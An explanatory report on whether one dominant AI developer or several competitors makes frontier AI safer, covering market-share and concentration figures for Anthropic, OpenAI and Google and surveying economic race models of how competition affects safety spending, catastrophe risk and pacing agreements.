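# One dominant AI company or several competitors: effects on safety, accountability and customer control

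## What market dominance means and how the AI market stands

Very few companies sell the most advanced artificial intelligence. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) counted only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as frontier developers, meaning companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Competition authorities usually ask how having so few sellers affects prices and quality. A separate question is whether the public is safer when one company leads by a wide margin or when several of similar strength compete, since these companies' products can give wrong medical advice, help an attacker break into computers or, in the cases that worry researchers most, act outside human control.

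The case for one leader is that it has less reason to hurry and is easier to watch. A company with no close rival can hold a model back for another three months of testing without losing its customers. Inspectors can concentrate on one set of laboratories, and a government that wants a change has only one chief executive to persuade. Equal competitors may each release early for fear that the others will. The problem is that a company with a lead can be cautious but doesn't have to be.

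The case for several companies is that each limits the others. A regulator can compare one developer's results with another's, customers who distrust a supplier can switch to another, and no single board decides for everyone. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* that if AI systems ever match people at every cognitive task, a concentrated market would probably give the companies that control them unprecedented social and political power. But competition among several companies also pushes them to move too fast.

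### Three ways to be ahead

How much weight either case deserves depends on how far ahead the leading company is, and in what. For safety purposes, a dominant firm is one so far ahead in capability, sales or both that rivals and customers barely constrain it. Goldstein and Salib write that the usual economic signs of such market power are that the company charges too much or sells a worse product than it could. Skimping on safety would also lower quality, though buyers may not notice.

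Share of sales is the most familiar measure of market dominance. It shows whose products people depend on and who has the revenue to pay for the next round of development. A capability lead is the gap between the leading developer's best model and its closest rival's, measured in test results or months. It determines how long the leader could pause before anyone caught up. The amount of computing power a company controls, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models, limits what it can attempt next.

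A company can have one of these without the others. In 2017 Google had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. As Goldstein and Salib point out, it looked like the obvious future monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic then overtook it.

### Market share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A company's market share is its sales divided by the sales of all companies in the market. To turn a list of shares into one number, competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index: they square each company's percentage share and add up the squares. A single company with the whole market scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. A market with shares of 80, 10 and 10 comes out at

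80² + 10² + 10² = 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600

and a market with shares of 40, 40 and 20 at

40² + 40² + 20² = 1,600 + 1,600 + 400 = 3,600.

Both markets have three sellers. Squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight, so the leader in the first market accounts for 6,400 of its 6,600 points. The 2023 US merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated, and the second market is also well above that threshold. Any market with only three sellers exceeds it, because even three equal shares, once squared, add up to 3,333 points.

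A high score on the index means that a market has few sellers, but not necessarily that one of them dominates. A market split evenly between two companies scores 5,000, though neither dominates the other. The companies' individual shares show whether one is much larger than the rest. Neither the index nor the shares measure how capable each company's models are.

### The natural-monopoly debate

Some markets tend towards one seller without any misconduct. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two companies would produce Q₁ and Q₂ of that total, the condition is C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). High start-up costs combined with low running costs can create a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make every ping-pong ball the world wants. A second factory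 would be wasteful, and if somebody built one, the two owners would cut their prices to the running cost and neither would recover the cost of building their factory.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the same structure. Training a model is a huge one-off expense (more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), but answering each further question costs very little, so the average cost per question falls as the number of users grows. Users also generate data that improves the model, and the better model attracts more users, so a small early lead grows. Korinek and Vipra count skilled researchers among the key inputs and write that economies of scale may concentrate the market over time. AI systems that speed up AI research could widen a lead further. Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a financial crash like the railway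 busts could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Goldstein and Salib, writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, reject the diagnosis. Their main argument is that competitors can imitate leading models cheaply. They cite an estimate that training costs halve about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a model nearly as good as the best one costs far less to make. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which was far better than GPT-4, cost just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves it out too, and that others can now repeat the result for about the same sum.

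They also think the fixed costs look large only in isolation. Training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, compared with OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in running costs and more than $13 billion in expected revenue in 2025. They think this leaves room for more than one seller. They argue that user data has lost much of its importance since late 2024, because progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers inside virtual environments that engineers build. They also defend a modest amount of market power, because the prospect of temporary profits gives companies a reason to fund innovation, as it does with patents.

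Customers' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* describes a study that surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025 and found that most of their organisations used several companies' models at once. This makes it easier to move work between models, though switching costs vary. Three of the study's four authors work for Charles River Associates, a consultancy, two of them in its competition practice.

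The market also includes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run a copy. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two of these, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. In *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, Kharazian (2026), an economist at the payments company Ramp, reports that open models take only about 1% of business spending on AI, not counting the copies that businesses run themselves. Kharazian says that, like low-cost airlines, open models mainly limit what the big sellers can charge.

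This argument is persuasive about prices but less so about safety. Cheap imitation almost guarantees that the leader will have a competitor six months behind it, but not one level with it. A company that stayed six months ahead could reach every dangerous capability first while still charging competitive prices. The gap can also change. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weight model 12 points behind the leader on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index, but the new version uses different tests, which may explain some of the increase. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

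### How GPT-4 lost its lead

OpenAI was once the clear leader in the AI market. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and when Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper that September, they wrote that the model had a significant technological lead and that OpenAI had most of the market's sales. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers and their choices are converted into chess-style ratings. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding.

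The ratings show how close the field had become. If one model's rating exceeds another's by Δ points, the chance that people prefer its answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model was rated 1,340 and Google DeepMind's 1,303, which gives OpenAI's model a 55.3% chance of being preferred. Against the original GPT-4, which was rated 1,186, the newer OpenAI model has about a 71% chance.

The sixteen laboratories had overtaken an OpenAI model from early 2023, but OpenAI still held first place. It had issued seven updates in under twenty months, several shortly after a rival took the top spot, and had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. It kept a significant lead in users and revenue but lost the wide capability lead that would have allowed it to slow down.

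### The market at the end of 2026

One indicator of sales is the share of American businesses that pay each AI company in a given month. Ramp tracks this share using data from its corporate cards and bill-payment service, which cover more than 85,000 businesses. Anthropic's share was 43.5% in August 2026 and 43.8% in September, while OpenAI's was 39.5% and then 40.6%. For October, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported 44.8% for Anthropic, 40.6% for OpenAI and 6.3% for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which had gained 2.2 points in a month.

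A business can pay more than one supplier, so these figures are not market shares. In October, 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, but the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both.

Ramp's customers are also an unusual group. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's overall figure of 55.9% for September with the 19.8% that the US Census Bureau found in a nationally representative survey in the spring. Ramp counts payments during the month, while the Census Bureau counts use in the previous two weeks, but the gap still suggests that Ramp's numbers don't represent the whole economy. They also leave out free tools, staff who use personal accounts, and the general public, which is a large omission because OpenAI alone serves around a billion users.

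Ramp also tracks spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI developers bill, for a smaller set of customers that it does not consider representative. Anthropic received 60.5% of this spending in the week ending October 23, and OpenAI received 35.1%. Together with the small remainder, those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,900, close to the 5,000 that two equal companies would score. The split is not stable, having been 51.3% to 44.2% four weeks earlier. Kharazian adds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two companies' revenue, so a fairly small number of large buyers could change the shares substantially.

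The same two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead independent tests of capability, with Google close behind. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest model 65 points on the Intelligence Index, the highest of 74 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra follows with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Google's best model trailed the leader by eight points, and models from five companies shared the first places on the index's nine tests.

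Other rankings are broadly similar but have different leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of work in fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

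Ranking developers by computing power gives yet another order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI ranks first and Google DeepMind second, but their uncertainty ranges overlap so much that either could have led.

| Company | Share of token spending, October 2026 (Ramp's smaller sample) | Best Intelligence Index score, November 2026 | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
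|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60.5% | 65 | 1.19 million |
| OpenAI | 35.1% | 62 | 1.74 million |
| Google | 1.9% | 60 | 1.58 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, some of which compete with them, and Anthropic rents some from SpaceX, whose own models are among its rivals. Ownership is moving into fewer hands: Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all that manufacturers have sold since 2022, by the count in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

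On this evidence, no company is dominant. Anthropic comes nearest, but it leads in capability by only a few points on one index, and OpenAI's best model finished ahead on Kan and colleagues' test. At least half of the businesses in Ramp's sample that pay for AI already pay both companies. Prices are also falling, by 21% per token in a single month on Kharazian's figures, which would be unlikely if one seller faced little competition. The market is still highly concentrated, with two strong sellers to business and a third company close to them in capability. No single company currently leads by enough to have time to spare, and the nearest real example is OpenAI in 2023.

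## How the number of rivals changes the pressure to cut safety

A company that sells a dangerous AI model does not suffer all of the resulting harm. If someone uses the model to make fake sexual images of a real person, the victim suffers psychologically and socially. The hazard externality is the danger a developer creates but ignores because it falls on others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts such harm to third parties among the market failures of AI, and also lists the pressure to keep up with less cautious rivals.

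Monopolists and companies with rivals both ignore harm to others, but only companies with rivals have to worry about being overtaken. It is not obvious how much that worry grows when a market goes from two companies to three or five. Researchers can't rerun the AI market with a different number of companies, so they use mathematical race models, in which developers can give up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. In most of these models, more rivals mean more danger, but that result depends on a few debatable assumptions.

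### A race in which a lead pays for safety

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n companies race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each company has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because they never finish their AIs.

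A working AI is worth 1 to the company that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A company that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The companies don't mind who wins when e = 0, but at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose every company knows every other company's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It will stay behind as long as

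s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity were half as strong, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

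The number of companies matters because it shrinks the lead. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each company's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill decides the race and that skimping on safety gains little. The leader's average lead is then μ/(n + 1), which falls as n grows. Averaging over all possible leads gives the risk of disaster with two or more companies:

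Risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n)

The last term applies only when μ is at least as large as e. For full enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability of 2, the formula gives

two companies: 1 − 2/3 + 1/(3 × 4) = 0.417

five companies: 1 − 2/6 + 1/(6 × 32) = 0.672

So the risk rises from about 42% to about 67%, while the average lead falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

Reducing enmity lowers the risk regardless of the number of companies. With e = 0.5, the two risks fall to 23% and 45%. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, showed that companies could reduce enmity by agreeing in advance to give away part of the winner's profits. If the winner donated half, and every company valued the donations as highly as its own success, effective enmity would halve. They also found that companies would often gain by joining, provided the agreement took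 effect only once everyone had signed.

The result also depends on what the companies know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases, and their formulas give these risks for the same values of e and μ:

| What each company knows | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
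| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safer when companies can't tell whether they are behind, because they have less reason to take risks. Adding companies can reduce the danger when each company knows only its own capability, an exception to the rule that more companies mean more danger. Only weak companies take risks in that case, and a weak company is less likely to win against more rivals. If skill matters a great deal (μ = 5, with e = 0.5), the risk is 3.0% with two companies and 1.3% with five. Public test rankings probably put today's developers closer to the last row of the table, although these developers keep some of their strongest models private.

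### Why a company on its own looks perfectly safe

A company with no rivals would choose s = 1 in this model, and the risk would be zero. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about real monopolies. Armstrong and colleagues give companies only one reason to skimp on safety, the fear of losing, and a monopolist has no rival to lose to. In the model, it also bears the full harm of a disaster, loses nothing by waiting and knows exactly how safe its AI is. A real dominant firm might want its revenue sooner or misjudge the danger.

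A monopolist might expect other people to bear most of the harm from an unsafe product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with this case. A safe product earns the company a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe product does harm of D, of which the company pays only L in liability. In the simplest version, which has one period and no testing, the monopolist releases its product whenever the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L). Release is worthwhile for society only when that chance is below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D).

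Suppose consumers gain C = 1, the harm is D = 10 and the company's liability is 1. Even without competitors, a monopolist will release a product that has a 49% chance of being unsafe, while society's limit is about 17%. The monopolist's limit matches society's only if liability equals D/(1 + C), which is 5 here. A monopoly therefore removes the race between companies but not the hazard externality.

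### Whether a third or fourth rival adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues treat precautions as a choice that slows a company down, but don't account for the resources they use. In practice a company has a limited number of chips and researchers, and those it assigns to safety are not available for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes this limit in its model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives with a higher risk of catastrophe.

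In their model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the danger, if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe if another firm caused it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

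*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a more extreme version of this argument. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, and making it worse doesn't slow anyone down. Assuming that it affects payoffs this way is a strong assumption, because a company that thought its own haste raised the danger would have some reason to wait.

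Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. In a market with few firms, the extra resources may reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. Reducing the number of firms can therefore sometimes improve welfare. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and capability. However, the critical size is theoretical, so a competition authority can't use it to determine whether three companies are already too many.

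Polborn had reached a different answer a year earlier. In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, every company ends up with a product, and the least restrained product determines the danger to all. A company that is more careful than its most reckless rival loses ground without making anyone safer, so they all match that rival. Let v be the value the most eager company puts on winning, compared with its loss in a catastrophe, and let α measure how decisive a technical advantage is. If risk rises in a straight line as companies loosen their restraints, the chance of catastrophe with N companies is

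P = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]

With v = 0.1 and α = 30, this gives 42% for two companies, 39% for three, 32% for five and 21% for ten. A single developer would be safest, two companies are the most dangerous case, and each further rival reduces the danger. A small advantage often decides the winner between two companies but rarely does among ten, so with more rivals each company gains less from recklessness, while a catastrophe would harm it just as much.

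This result holds only if no company values winning more than it fears the catastrophe, and if the companies settle on the safest outcome the model allows. The model always has another stable outcome, in which every company is completely reckless, because no company can make the world safer by being careful alone.

Polborn's two models differ mainly in whether safety uses up resources. In the earlier one, tightening or loosening restraints uses none, so adding a company takes no resources from safety. The later one includes a budget, which seems closer to an industry where chips are scarce. But its assumption that more firms must share the same total is doubtful too, since a new entrant usually raises new money. Going from one company to two is dangerous in both models, but the effects of adding more companies after that differ.

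### How much each pressure contributes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these pressures with a model of a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

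Gan measures danger as a running total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant. The hurdle is the cut in H that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. The higher it is, the harder the developer races. For N competing developers the hurdle has three parts:

hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

The first part, r, is discounting, because money that arrives later is worth less. The second is the hazard externality: a catastrophe would destroy every developer's stake, but each considers only its own loss. The third is the contest for the prize, where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three developers, the parts are 0.25%, 0.50% and 7.5% a month, for a total of about 8.3%.

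Under a common rule that limits every developer at once, the hurdle is only 0.25%, because no developer gains or loses its place in the race and the rule accounts for the danger to all of them. A single developer would go at the same pace, since the other two parts of the hurdle disappear when N = 1.

| Market in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
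|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures are illustrations, because Gan assumed the inputs rather than estimating them from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that three competing developers would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The row for three developers therefore reflects an assumption, and only the differences between it and the other rows are results.

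The size of these differences depends on the starting risk. If three developers racing at full speed face a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main version. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of catastrophic risk of 5% to 10%. When the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes developers choose the assumed research share, so the main calibration no longer works.

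The contest appears to be the most important pressure, but its share of the risk reduction depends on which pressure is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, which leaves only 39% of that reduction for the contest to explain. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every reason to hurry three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%.

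Gan's finding that developers race harder when there are more of them also depends on the assumption that total danger at any given research share stays the same when another developer joins, so each is responsible for a smaller part of it. Gan also tried a version in which every developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle then rises from 7.5% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three, but falls back to 7.5% with five. It falls because each developer has its own business to lose, so the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake as more join. In this version, more developers do not necessarily mean faster research. Total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated, from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

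### What slows the race in Gan's model

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves fairly little. If one of the three slows down to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement if the same limit applied to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral promises. They find that rivals should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution, and that everyone can end up better off, UChicago Harris reports. Both models predict that rivals slow down when one company slows down a lot, but the effect appears modest in Gan's.

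Safety audits have a limited effect as well, because developers respond by racing faster. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power in the model, developers increased research from 50% to 75%, which left nothing for customers, and the risk fell only to 54%. With a common rule on research, the same safety share lowered the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to leave the speed of the race unchanged. The model probably exaggerates how readily developers would abandon their customers, since it counts no income from them during the takeoff period.

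Open publication works much better, at least in its ideal form. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, so each developer would weigh the full added danger against its own gain from going faster. Research would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work private, which restores part of the advantage of being first. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

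### When companies wait for each other

Competition can also make companies too slow to release products. Choi and colleagues add a second company to their model and let each choose between releasing its product now and testing it first. A release reveals whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later. The two products' risks are linked because AI developers build on similar methods.

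Suppose testing catches every unsafe product, and there is a 55% chance that both products are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe. A safe product earns 1 in each period and an unsafe one costs the company 1. A company that releases early on its own can expect to lose 0.10 in the first period (0.45 − 0.55). Its reward is a larger share of the market later, if the products turn out to be safe:

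- If the first company keeps 80% of the market, its extra 30 points are worth 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135. This is more than the loss, so both companies release early, although together they would earn more by waiting.
- If it keeps 70%, the gain is 0.09. A company will wait if its rival waits, but release if its rival releases, because the two then split the first period's loss. Choi and colleagues put this case down to the fear of missing out.
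- If it keeps 60%, the gain is only 0.045, and both wait.

If testing is unreliable, a company's best way to learn about its own product may be to watch what happens to its rival's. Both companies may therefore hold back, even when they would earn more in total if both released. In the model, as the chance of an unsafe product rises, companies go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When the chance is high enough, no company releases early, with or without competition.

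Delaying a release too long reduces the companies' profits, but it harms the public only if an early release would have been worth its risks. When the possible harm is very large, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually better off if both companies wait. OpenAI's quick updates to GPT-4 look more like premature release than waiting, although their timing alone doesn't show that the company cut any tests short.

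### What the models leave out

Of these models, only Choi and colleagues' includes legal liability. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear whether existing law can deal with harm from AI, because victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and developers, app makers and users share responsibility. If courts made developers pay for more of the harm, the hazard externality would shrink regardless of the number of companies in the market.

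The race models also leave out reputation. A company whose product fails in public may lose customers, and this gives it more reason to be careful when customers can switch to a rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should encourage considerable spending on safety for many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from quality. It also argues that frontier developers neglect research into catastrophic risks. If both claims are right, the race models are a better guide to rare disasters than to everyday failures such as wrong medical advice, which more competition could reduce.

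The models don't include a regulator who has to find out what companies are doing. Gan's model assumes that developers follow the common rule, even though one that secretly broke it would improve its chance of winning the prize. Gan's developers also don't change course during the race, whereas the two firms in a recent model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh do. An inspector who could see which company was ahead might step in before the runner-up caught up with the leader.

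The models' most serious omission for the choice between one company and several may be the distinction between foreign and domestic rivals. They count every competitor in the race, but a national government can reduce only the number at home. If American developers merged into one, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers would still compete with it, so the merged company would not be free of competitive pressure like the monopolist in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Governments feel the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues note that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks others are not doing the same.

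## What a developer does with a wide lead

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more care as its lead grows, because it only wants to win the race and has no other use for its lead. A real company also earns money from being ahead, and if it slows down, rivals catch up and take some of that money. A leader that cares about profit will slow down only if the danger to its own business outweighs that loss.

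### When slowing down pays

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. It responds to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing.

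There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because the leader's existing model stays dangerous until safety catches up.

If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, the firm's profit is

profit = e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much its own progress helps and β how much its rival's progress hurts. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

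When firms follow what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, the lagging firm always races to catch up. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If that distance is zero, the leader pauses immediately, and if it is infinite, the leader never pauses. The leader also never pauses if safety is already far behind, because a long pause would reduce its growth and still leave it exposed to the danger.

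How the firms behave depends on the hazard λ, the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold. In the simplest version λ is constant. A racing firm gains 1 − g more capability per period than one that keeps level with safety. If both firms race, each one's profit therefore grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that slows down loses growth of (1 − g)α. Comparing λ with these two amounts gives three regions, shown here with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5:

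| Hazard | Range in the example | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and neither would stick to a joint slowdown |
| Between the two amounts | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing can last, but all-out racing cannot |

A risk classed as low here can still be large in absolute terms. At a hazard of 0.3, two firms that raced for five periods would have a 78% chance of disaster, yet racing would still be more profitable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g were 0.9, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

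### Why a wider lead can make a firm less cautious

In the middle region, the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. Suppose λ = 0.9, firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per period, and a firm gains 1 unit of capability by racing for one period. The leader is level with the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. Measured against its current profit, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival also slows down once it has caught up, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing.

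The size of the lead matters too. With these numbers, the formulas in the model make slowing down, with a rival that reciprocates, worth

1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3) × e^(−6G)

where G is the lead. At G = 0.1 this is 0.370, but at G = 0.3 it is 0.344, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing. A leader more than about 0.29 ahead would therefore race forever. It would lose its advantage by slowing down, and the benefit of joint restraint would arrive only after the rival had caught up, which takes longer when the lead is wide. Above the upper boundary the danger is great enough that a leader level with the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

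This is close to the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, because the two models let a leader do different things. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can turn its whole lead into safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a leader can't use its spare time to solve safety problems sooner. That leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting a careful company in front. But Fudenberg and Koh include the income a leader gives up by waiting, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

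### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company may not notice at once that a rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly breaks a joint slowdown can race for a time L before its rival reacts, gaining a lead of L(1 − g).

In the middle region, pacing can last only if cheating is detected after a short delay. With the numbers above and both firms starting level, the limit is about 0.6 of a period, by which time the firm that cheated is 0.3 ahead. If detection takes longer, a firm gains by cheating even though its rival will start racing as soon as it finds out. The delay makes no difference in the other two regions, because pacing fails at any delay when the hazard is low and can last at any delay when it is high.

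Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. A firm could do this by admitting an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with staff-like access. A dominant firm would have less reason to do so, since it has no close rival to reassure.

### A company with no rival at all

Without the second firm, the remaining firm would still be tempted to advance faster than its safety work. Suppose its profit grows at rate a as its capability rises. By the same reasoning, it would race past the threshold whenever the hazard was below (1 − g)a, because the extra growth would be worth more than the profits it was risking. With a = 1 and g = 0.5, it would accept any hazard below 0.5.

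That calculation includes only the firm's own losses. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and they note that firms would find pacing easier if they also counted some of the harm to society. Suppose outsiders would lose nine times as much as the firm. If the firm also had to pay for their losses, it would stop at a hazard of 0.05, a tenth of the level it would otherwise accept. The difference between these two levels is the hazard externality, as in Choi and colleagues' example of a monopoly.

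A monopolist does have one reason to take its time. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces sales it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a company earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $13 billion from the next one, launching it adds only $3 billion. A newcomer that took over the market with the same model would gain the full $13 billion.

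The replacement effect is weaker when someone else could launch the new product first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may then have more reason to hurry than the newcomer. If a rival's launch would leave the company in the example with $4 billion a year, launching first is worth $9 billion to it. That threat is realistic in AI because imitation is cheap, so only a leader that felt very secure would be likely to slow down for Arrow's reason. The replacement effect also reduces what a monopolist gains by replacing a risky model with a safer one.

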